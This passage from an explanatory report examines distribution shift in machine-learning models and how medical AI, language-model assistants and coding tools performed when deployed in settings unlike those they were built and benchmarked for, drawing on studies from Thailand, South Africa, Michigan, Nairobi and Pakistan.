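- **Covariate shift** means that P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. The clinic's patients are older, so their X-rays look different on average, but any particular X-ray means the same thing in both places.
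- **Label shift** means that P(Y) changes while P(X|Y), the way each condition looks, stays the same. TB affects 20% of the hospital's patients and 2% of the clinic's, but it looks the same on an X-ray.
- **Concept shift** means that P(Y|X) changes. Many of the clinic's patients have recovered from TB, so a scar that usually meant active disease at the hospital usually means healed disease at the clinic.

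These categories overlap. Suppose the model flags 90% of patients who have TB and 10% of those who don't. At the hospital, 69% of the patients it flags have TB, but at the clinic only 16% do, so the label shift has also changed P(Y|X). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) recognizes only two main types, covariate and concept shift, and by its formulas this example is concept shift.

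The type of shift affects whether a clinic can notice and correct it. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines systems that answer only when they are confident enough. When 30% of requests fell outside one system's scope, its precision dropped to 75%. Reweighting the old data to match the new mix brought precision back to 94%, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. Concept shift is harder to deal with if the inputs look the same as before, because it can be detected only by checking the system's answers against new correct ones. For TB, the clinic would need laboratory tests to get those correct answers, and it would not notice the failure until it ran them.

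In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out that a different population and a fault in the data pipeline can produce the same observed shift in a model's inputs. If blood-test results start to go missing, for example, doctors may be ordering fewer tests, or the link to the laboratory may be down. Retraining the model could help if doctors have changed their habits, but it would be the wrong remedy for a broken link.

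### How researchers build and score a benchmark

One method is to damage existing test data. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, such as blur, fog and image compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. A photograph of a toucan still shows a toucan after fog is added, so the original labels remain correct.

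For each type of corruption, they compare a model's error rates at the five levels (E₁ to E₅) with those of AlexNet, an early neural network (A₁ to A₅):

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

The final score is the average over all 15 types, as a percentage. ResNet-50, a later network, made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean photographs but scored 77% on the corrupted ones, so its advantage shrank. *LAION-C* (2025) presents evidence that ImageNet-C may no longer be hard enough for modern vision models, which do much worse on a new set of distortions.

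Another method is to split real data by place, time or group. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets of this kind. One of them, Camelyon17, contains tissue slides from five hospitals. Models trained to find tumours on slides from some of the hospitals were right 93.2% of the time on new slides from the same hospitals and 70.3% of the time on slides from a different one. Part of that gap could arise because the other hospital's slides are harder to read. For some datasets, the benchmark reports accuracy for the worst-scoring group instead of average accuracy. A model that detects abusive online comments was right 92.2% of the time overall but 56.0% of the time for the demographic group on which it did worst.

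Koh and colleagues chose shifts for WILDS that substantially reduce performance, so the benchmark can't show how often shifts in general do so. All ten main datasets show a drop, but this is no evidence that most new hospitals or roads would cause one. An appendix describes five datasets where the shift did little harm, including one of road scenes from different locations.

The right way to split the data depends on how people will use the model. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for tabular data, gives the example of two analysts with the same bank records. One wants to find fraud among past transactions, so a random split is fair. The other wants to stop fraud in future transactions, so the test data must be more recent than the training data, because a random split would make the model look too good.

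The benchmark compares 11 models on 142 datasets. Foundation models, which learn from many tables before seeing the one at hand, did best on small datasets and random splits. Older types of models did better on very large datasets and when the test data came from unseen groups, such as a new hospital. A hospital that chose a model from a ranking based on random splits could easily pick the wrong one.

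A weak model may show only a small drop in performance under a shift because it already performs poorly without one. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for predicting how road users will move, therefore gives each model two scores. "Quality" compares the model with a naive model, and "stability" compares it with its own performance without the shift.

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) sorted real requests to OpenAI's models by month, type of user and place, and fine-tuned small open language models on one group's requests. They then compared each model with one trained on requests like those in the test. The models trained on a different group's requests lost 73% of these comparisons on average.

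The 73% figure is how often a language-model judge preferred the rival's answer, even if only slightly. It is not a drop in accuracy, since two equally good models would each lose about half the time, or less if there were ties. The models were also small, and the requests dated from 2023 and 2024. The result is good evidence that local data helps small specialized models, but weak evidence about today's largest ones.

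### Does accuracy on familiar data carry over?

Accuracy on familiar data often predicts at least how models will rank on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found this pattern across many models tested on photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures. The correlation was weaker for the Camelyon17 tissue slides and for some artificial corruptions.

Even with a perfect correlation, a hospital would not know how accurate its model will be. If every model loses 20 points at a new site, the best model still ranks first, but its accuracy may have dropped from 90% to 70%. Predicting the size of the drop requires some data from the site. *TabMF* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.93 between the drop in accuracy and the measured distance from training data to shifted data. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only nine tasks.

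The correlation can also reverse. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated* (2022) reports cases where models that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data, on Camelyon17 and four of five other datasets. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that mislabelled data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this reversal.

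Relying on a cue that exists only in the training setting can have the same effect. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink raised the model's score on similar images, but a clinic that runs the model before a doctor has seen the patient would have no ink marks. In effect, the model depended on a doctor having already judged the lesion, and nobody had listed that as a supporting condition.

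Averages can hide these reversals. Suppose that at a new hospital, model A is right for 70% of patients with fluid around the lungs and 70% of those without. Model B is right for 60% of patients with fluid and 90% of those without. If half the patients have fluid, B has the better average (75% versus 70%) but is worse for the patients with fluid.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched existing benchmarks for such groups. On 71,433 chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, models' accuracy correlated strongly with their accuracy on familiar data (0.86). But on a subset of 55,000 of those X-rays, the correlation was −0.60.

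The search was for negative correlations, so some of this could be an artefact of the search. But the result also held on models that were not used to choose the subset, and in one dataset of drawings and photographs the largest such subset was only 6% of the test data, so the search doesn't find a large subset everywhere. The result doesn't show that any real clinic serves a population like the 55,000.

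These findings make it risky to choose a model by its average score alone. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further, arguing that most leading benchmarks don't include the shifts that would expose a model's reliance on misleading cues. On those benchmarks, a model like the one that relied on ink could do well on both the familiar and the shifted data.

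Training methods designed for unfamiliar data have not solved the problem. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully run standard training matched or beat them. Koh and colleagues found much the same on nine of their ten datasets. The exception was the online comments, where giving more weight to the worst group raised its accuracy from 56% to 70%.

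### Models with equal scores

A training process is **underspecified** if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues trained models repeatedly on the same data, changing only arbitrary details such as the random numbers that set a model's starting point. They then ran **stress tests**, which check behaviour that an ordinary test misses, such as how a model handles images from a different type of camera. Models with nearly identical scores on the ordinary test got noticeably different stress-test results. This happened in every application they studied, including medical imaging and predictions from patient records.

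With underspecification, one copy of a model may work at the clinic and another may not, and the hospital can't tell from the test score which one it has. The ink problem is different because training on the marked photographs pushes every model toward the same bad cue.

Models with equal scores can disagree on many cases, even on familiar data. Two models that are each right for 900 of 1,000 patients can disagree about as many as 200 of them if they make their mistakes on different people. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that equally valid medical models can put the same patient in different risk categories. More capable models disagreed less. Combining several models and giving no answer when they disagreed also helped.

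The problem may be less serious in some cases. After excluding two WILDS datasets with small test groups, Koh and colleagues found that results varied between training runs by 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on familiar data. They suggest this may be because they trained on data from several places and used separate shifted data to choose between models. A hospital usually can't check how its supplier trained and chose its model, so it would be sensible to repeat any local test after the supplier retrains it.

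### What a benchmark usually holds fixed

To measure the effect of a change in data, researchers try to keep everything else the same. Navarro and colleagues present this as an advantage of their method. They re-split existing recordings, so the format and quality of the data don't vary. That makes for a clean experiment, but it leaves out much of the deployment context:

- **The task.** *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes a study that compared what clinicians said they needed from AI with the available clinical benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks did not meet those needs, and none existed for the most urgently requested tasks.
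- **Capturing the input.** Each test case begins with a file that somebody managed to record. A patient whose X-ray machine was broken isn't in the dataset.
- **The user.** According to *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), evaluations of language models often treat the model in isolation instead of as part of a product with a particular interface, workflow and set of users.
- **Equipment and connections.** AI agents carry out tasks by calling other software, or "tools". *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) notes that current benchmarks assume these tools respond correctly and on time.
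- **Action on the output.** A correct answer earns full marks even if a busy nurse would never have opened it.
- **Upkeep.** *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) cites a count in which 83% of evaluations focused on technical correctness and only 5% looked at behaviour over time.

### How much can accuracy improve the result?

Imagine a screening system for which 80% of the images are usable, the software is reachable 90% of the time, the model is right 95% of the time, and staff act on 70% of its outputs. If these are independent, the share of cases that benefit is

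0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 0.48

So a model with 95% accuracy helps in fewer than half of the cases. Improving each step in turn gives:

| Change | Cases that benefit |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Model accuracy from 95% to 99% | 50% |
| Software reachable 99% of the time instead of 90% | 53% |
| Usable images from 80% to 95% | 57% |
| Outputs acted on from 70% to 85% | 58% |

Even a perfect model would help in only about 50% of cases. The figures are invented, but improving any step that is already close to 100% can't add much.

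Accuracy matters more for preventing harm. With these numbers, staff act on a wrong output in about 25 of every 1,000 cases, and raising accuracy to 99% cuts that to about 5. If a wrong output leads to unnecessary surgery, that reduction could easily matter more than the small gain in the number of patients helped. The calculation also counts every correct output that staff act on as a benefit, although some of those patients would have received the right care anyway.

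The steps probably aren't independent either. The four failure rates add up to 65%, so if no case has more than one failure, only 35% of cases benefit. If all the other failures happen in cases that staff would have ignored, 70% benefit. Failures may well cluster, because a clinic with a poor camera may also have a poor connection. More than 48% of all cases would then benefit, but the worst clinics would do much worse than average. Multiplying the success rates gives the right answer without assuming independence if each rate is measured only on the cases that got through the earlier steps.

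### Can benchmarks include the missing conditions?

A benchmark designer could reply that most of these conditions are just more kinds of shift. If X includes the state of the internet connection, an outage is a change in P(X), and researchers can simulate it, as some already do. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) tests models that combine several types of input, such as images and sound, when one input is corrupted or missing.

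Researchers have tested changes in equipment and connections most thoroughly. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* reports that agents' average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 when their tools were deliberately made to fail. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its normal score than one with 20 billion. The software around the model made a difference, which suggests that better error handling may help more than a bigger model. *Bench2Robust* (2026) also includes silent failures, in which a tool returns wrong data that looks valid.

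But somebody has to decide which faults to simulate, and how often. In the tests for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), 30% of the faults are timeouts and 15% are network failures, and all of them are temporary. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), one of Google's tools for building agents retries a failed call up to three times. Three quick retries may be enough for a brief fault, but not for a 13-minute power cut that also takes down the network. Thirteen minutes was the median length of the power cuts that sensors recorded at health facilities in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

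Users are harder to simulate. Many benchmarks for agents use a language model to play the customer. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues compared these simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations were least accurate at representing speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people and found that the simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. A system could pass this kind of test and still struggle with a patient who is confused or in a hurry.

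Conditions that develop after installation are the hardest to include in a benchmark. Nurses may start ignoring a system after a week of false alarms, or trust it so much that they stop checking its output, and the hospital may stop paying for updates. Researchers could simulate these conditions, but they would first have to know how staff at that hospital behave. A simulation also can't include a condition that nobody thought of, such as the mains frequency in Banjul.

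Even so, fault benchmarks could help with forecasting if someone combines the drop in performance they measure with a site's records of how often faults occur. Suppose an agent scores 8.08 on a normal day and 3.23 on a day with faults, as in the tool experiment. A clinic with faults on one day in ten could expect an average of about 7.6, and one with faults every other day could expect about 5.7. Each clinic would have to count its own days with faults, which it could do before buying anything.

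## What has happened when medical AI was used in clinics unlike those it was built for?

Medical AI allows the closest comparison with donated hospital equipment, because both go into the same kinds of clinic.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, may cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand had around 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take ten weeks to reply. Google had a model that detected signs of the disease with over 90% accuracy and could in principle return a result in under ten minutes, so it installed the system in 11 Thai clinics.

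For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed the nurses at work, interviewed them, and found that the model needed better photographs than the clinics could easily take. Its makers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones, which it might misread. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

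Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. That was hard for patients who had no car or couldn't easily miss work, and nurses resented it when they thought the eye looked healthy. The system also had to upload every image, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

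Google had already tested the model on Thai patients. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) used 25,326 images from the national screening programme, but all of them were gradable, so the test couldn't show how many photographs would be unusable. A shift benchmark could have revealed this problem if it had included every photograph the clinics took and counted the rejections. It would not have revealed the slow uploads or the long journeys.

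Google's researchers changed the procedure during the study so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's records, and the system no longer referred those patients automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This fixed part of the mismatch without changing the model, but it took some of the specialists' time that the system was meant to save.

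The accuracy results, published later, were good. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. A review, *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, reports that the system in this study caught 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 95.4% of patients without it (its specificity). The system was about as accurate as the specialists who checked every image as a safety measure.

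Beede's team did its fieldwork alongside a study of the system's performance in the clinics, and the dates suggest it was this one. If so, the model was accurate and hard to use in the same period, rather than failing in 2020 and succeeding later.

A rough calculation shows how both can be true. The accuracy figures imply that about one patient in six had sight-threatening disease. Suppose 1,000 patients come in, 170 of them have the disease, and the system rejects a fifth of the photographs, whether or not the patient has the disease. About 166 patients without the disease then have to travel because their photographs were rejected. Among the 800 patients whose photographs are accepted, a specificity of 95.4% produces only about 31 false alarms. Rejections would cause roughly five times as many unnecessary trips as false alarms would. This calculation mixes figures from two studies and treats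 each patient as one photograph, and diseased eyes may be harder to photograph, so the true ratio could be quite different.

The programme has continued. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* reports that over 200,000 people have been screened worldwide, and in 2024 the company licensed the model to firms in India and Thailand that aim to provide six million free screenings over ten years. These figures don't show how many patients got treatment. Cameras still limit screening in poorer settings. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* notes that using handheld cameras without eye drops to widen the pupil has reportedly cut the share of gradable images by about 20%.

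A trial in Rwanda tested whether patients are more likely to see a specialist if they get their results immediately. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that the software flagged 275 of 827 patients for referral. Researchers randomly assigned these patients to hear the result immediately or to wait for a human grader. Of those who heard immediately, 51.5% went to their appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited (p = 0.048). The difference is barely statistically significant, but it is plausible because patients are easy to talk to while they are still in the clinic. Nearly half of those who heard immediately still didn't go, so getting treatment probably also depends on transport and money.

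### Tuberculosis X-rays and the threshold problem

Software that reads chest X-rays for TB gives each image a score, and the health programme chooses a threshold. People whose images score above it get a laboratory test of their sputum, the mucus they cough up. According to *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, a study in Manila, the software has performed about as well as human readers both in clinics and in community screening, which matters where there is no radiologist. WHO recommends the software, but also recommends that programmes work out the threshold for their own population.

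The right threshold depends partly on how common TB is. In the invented example below, a strict threshold catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, while a lenient one catches 95% and wrongly flags 30%. Each column covers 10,000 people.

| | 1% have TB | 10% have TB |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold: cases found | 80 of 100 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Strict threshold: laboratory tests | 575 | 1,250 |
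| Lenient threshold: cases found | 95 of 100 | 950 of 1,000 |
| Lenient threshold: laboratory tests | 3,065 | 3,650 |
| Extra tests for each extra case found | 166 | 16 |

Running 16 tests to find one more person with TB may be well worth it, but running 166 could use up a small laboratory's supplies. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a 2026 review, therefore leaves the choice of threshold to the programme, since it depends on local priorities and laboratory capacity as well as on how common the disease is.

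The scores can also shift. The same review notes that people who have had TB before may get high scores when they are healthy, and that the disease can look unusual in older people and people with HIV. The X-ray machine also affects scores. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) adds the software version as another factor. An update could therefore make a carefully chosen threshold wrong without any visible sign of a fault.

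In a survey in rural South Africa, Jana Fehr and colleagues (2021) used software to check X-rays for TB, with a low threshold of 25 on a 100-point scale so as to miss fewer cases. They screened 9,914 people and confirmed TB in 99, including 19 whose X-rays a radiologist had judged normal. The software raised more false alarms than the radiologist did, but its next version did about as well as the radiologist.

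To reset a threshold, a programme has to test some people who score below it, not just run the software for a few weeks. If it tests only people who score above 50, it will never find the cases that scored 40, and the threshold will seem to miss nobody. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* reports that most earlier studies either looked only at people with symptoms or tested symptom-free people only if their X-rays looked suspicious. There is therefore little evidence on people with no symptoms and mildly abnormal X-rays, who matter a great deal in community screening.

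A shift benchmark with X-rays from many countries could show that a threshold of 50 catches different shares of cases in different places. But benchmarks often report how well a model ranks sick people above healthy ones, a measure that doesn't use a threshold. A model could rank patients equally well in two clinics but need a threshold of 30 in one and 60 in the other. A benchmark also can't establish whether 16 tests or 166 is the better choice, because that depends on the laboratory.

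### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Mismatch can occur in rich countries too. Epic, an American company that supplies electronic records systems to many hospitals, built a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It developed the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three US health systems. Hundreds of hospitals had the model before any outside team published a thorough test of it.

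Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) carried out such a test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They measured how often Epic's model scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who didn't. Guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but Wong's team found 63%. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight alerts was for a patient with sepsis.

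Michigan had electricity, fast computers and plenty of doctors, so the shortages found in low-income countries can't explain this. Its patients and record-keeping may have differed from those at the original hospitals. Patrick Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that the model's score on the same measure ranged from 55% to 73% across nine hospitals in one US network, and that it did worse where sepsis and other serious illnesses were more common.

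Timing was probably part of the problem too. Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the model got 62% of pairs right when they used predictions from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they used only predictions from before doctors seemed to suspect sepsis, the figure fell to about chance. The model may have been picking up signs of the doctors' own suspicion, such as the tests they had ordered. If so, it had the same hidden weakness as the skin-cancer model that relied on surgical ink, because both depended on a doctor having already noticed something wrong.

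A shift benchmark was better placed to catch this case than any other here. Wong's team more or less followed a standard design for such benchmarks, testing the model on records from a hospital that had no part in its training. The benchmark would also have had to exclude predictions made after doctors began to act; otherwise the model would have received credit for the doctors' work. According to the health news site STAT, Epic revised the model in 2022 and began to recommend that hospitals train it on their own data before using it.

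Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) found better results with a different sepsis alarm at five US hospitals. Among patients it flagged before they received antibiotics, those whose doctors confirmed the alert within three hours were about 19% less likely to die in hospital than the rest. This suggests that an alarm's value depends on whether someone responds to it, but it doesn't prove that the alerts saved lives, because doctors may respond faster to some kinds of patient.

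### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who are not doctors but train for three years and then do an internship. In February 2024 Penda added a button called AI Consult to its electronic records. A clinician who pressed it sent the details of the visit, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI language model and got advice back.

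Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Clinicians rated only 31% of the responses, but 99.5% of those ratings were positive. Many pressed the button only for difficult cases. That is a weakness in a safety tool, because a clinician who is confident but wrong sees no reason to press the button.

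Some complaints resembled those about donated equipment. The network went down or the system froze. The model recommended drugs that weren't sold in Kenya and tests the clinics didn't do, and it mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

A panel of doctors later reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99% of the model's responses fitted local guidelines. Some of the mistakes were clear mismatches between the model and the clinics. The model read "FGC", which the clinicians used for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged a blood-oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, though that reading is normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level.

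Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of the visits, which isn't necessarily bad, since the panel had no safety concern about most of the original notes. The panel judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained a harmful recommendation. Clinicians adopted 67 of these at least partly, which is more worrying than the unchanged notes. The advice removed or reduced the risk in only about a fifth of the notes that were risky to begin with. Follow-up found no patients who had come to harm. The review covered only the longest of the four kinds of advice, which most clinicians rarely chose, so the rates may not apply to the tool as a whole.

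Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 visits and found no harmful advice in the 99 they could assess. If the true rate had been 7.8%, the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 3,000. The two groups must have looked at different kinds of responses or applied different standards, so a clinic has good reason to get an outside review as well as its own.

### From advice on request to automatic alerts

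In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that runs in the background and reviews each section of the record when the clinician finishes it. A green mark means no concern, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red pop-up means the clinician must read the advice before going on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had this version with 49 who didn't, over nearly 40,000 visits. The model also ran for the second group with its alerts hidden, so the researchers knew which alerts it would have shown.

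At first the new version made little difference. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts, so those who could were apparently clicking past them or not receiving them in time. By the end of the study, the share had fallen to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts but was still 40% among the others. The underlying model was GPT-4o throughout.

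Engineers also cut the average wait for a response to under three seconds. With many clinics using the system at once, responses had been arriving too late to help, a problem that testing before the launch had not shown. Penda changed the model's instructions so that it stopped recommending tests its clinics didn't have. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient left for the pharmacy, when advice on the prescription was useless, so coaches persuaded them to write during the visit. A respected colleague at each clinic promoted the tool, and managers showed clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's.

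Independent doctors who didn't know which group a visit came from then rated a sample of the records. In the main part of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant. The improvement is consistent with the idea that speed and coaching mattered, but the two periods' uncertainty ranges overlap, and the result for test-ordering errors got slightly worse. Penda also made all the changes at about the same time, so we can't tell which helped most.

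The doctors who gave these ratings judged written records, so a clinician who wrote fuller notes might have looked better without treating patients any differently. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance. The published figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it, so either care was poor even with AI or the standard was very demanding. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its staff co-wrote it.

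### Did patients benefit?

Korom's team found no significant difference in how patients felt eight days later. A larger study of patient outcomes followed almost immediately, with 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or dying.

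Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant, but doesn't mention that the raw rate was slightly higher with AI. The adjustment may well be right, since the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and only 9% of the control group's. Still, the result is weak evidence that the AI helped, because it changed direction after adjustment.

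The trial had enough patients to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which was a large improvement to expect in clinics that already audited their clinicians' work. WNYC reports that a conclusive trial would need about 139,000 people. Some clinicians in the control group may have used AI Consult in the earlier study, which ended four days before this one began. If they had learned from its alerts, the two groups would have been more alike than intended.

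Other results were better. A panel of Kenyan family doctors judged that the AI group more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The model cost about four cents per patient, not counting engineers or training, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance. The panel found no serious harm caused by the tool.

The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, but clinicians still fully followed only 20% and partly followed 57%. The panel thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases. Unlike the 2025 study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. This makes it a fairer test of ordinary conditions, but clinicians also had less encouragement to use it.

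Penda also met many of the other conditions the tool needed. It had used electronic records since 2017, its clinics had laboratories and pharmacies on site, and its quality team could monitor thousands of the model's responses a day. Obong'o and colleagues note that most Kenyan facilities have much weaker infrastructure. A rural clinic with paper records couldn't use AI Consult, however good the model was. But Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more where care is worse to begin with. If both are true, the clinics with the most to gain would also be the hardest to equip.

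Newer models would probably make fewer of the medical mistakes, but they wouldn't necessarily respond faster or lead clinicians to write notes during the visit. A benchmark of local cases could have caught the misread abbreviation and the altitude error, and researchers have since built such benchmarks. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 cases and scored whether each answer suited the setting. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from Rwandan community health workers. Neither kind of test would reveal slow responses across 15 busy clinics or a clinician clicking past a red alert.

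### Trained doctors in Pakistan

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial with 60 doctors in Pakistan. The trial's registration, Veeva's *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among medical doctors*, required each doctor to have had at least ten hours of instruction, including practice in checking a model's answers. Doctors who could then use a language model scored about 71% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those who had only conventional sources. Because both groups had the training, the trial shows that the model helped trained doctors, but not how much of that help depended on the training.

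A second trial tested whether such doctors would notice bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, some doctors received recommendations that included deliberate errors, while others received error-free ones. Although using the model was voluntary, diagnostic accuracy was about 73% among doctors given the errors and 85% among the others. Their training evidently didn't fully protect them. Clinicians in Nairobi had similarly adopted more than half of the harmful recommendations they received.

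These doctors worked on prepared cases, with the patient's history already taken and written down. Clinical officers in Nairobi had to take and record the history themselves while other patients waited, and whatever they left out never reached the model. The age of the model also limits what some of this research can show. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026), a study of Nigerian health workers published in November 2026, used ChatGPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022. By the time a careful field study appears, the clinic may be using a different model, and somebody has to check whether the results still apply.

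## Do language models, agents and self-driving cars fail in the same ways?

The sepsis alarm in Michigan showed that context mismatch isn't limited to poor countries, but it was a hospital system. This section examines public chatbots, coding tools and robotaxis to see whether the same causes explain failures outside hospitals and clinics.

### Medical chatbots and their users

In a study from Oxford, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some people could consult one of three language models, while a control group worked without them. According to the summary in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, the models performed strongly alone, but people who used them chose the right kind of care no more often than the control group and were worse at identifying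 the relevant conditions.

Bean's team found that users and models exchanged incomplete information and that users had trouble using the models' suggestions. A test of the model alone avoids both problems because it in effect supplies a user who leaves nothing out and recognizes good advice. Many real users don't meet this supporting condition.

The scenarios were imaginary, which may exaggerate the problem. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than someone reading about one, and cares more about the answer. But fear and pain could make real patients worse at explaining themselves.

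Medical expertise doesn't reliably solve the problem. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in the same summary, 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. The model did well alone, but access to it did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning. The trained doctors in Pakistan gained a lot from a model, so training may help, though the two trials also differed in other ways.

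Experts can also trust a model too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 736 decisions that 46 physicians who assess skin conditions made with a model's help. The researchers did not warn them that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall but also led them to accept some bad advice. The model's score alone would not have predicted this problem or the one in Bean's study, where people had trouble using good advice.

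### Programmers and unwritten rules

In 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the trial's abstract. The programmers completed 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. When tools were allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

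Tasks took 19% longer with AI (plausible range 2% to 39%). The programmers had overestimated how much the tools would speed them up, so a survey of users would not have revealed the slowdown.

METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers took part, along with 47 new ones. Tasks took the original group 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more) and the new group 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but it considers these figures unreliable.

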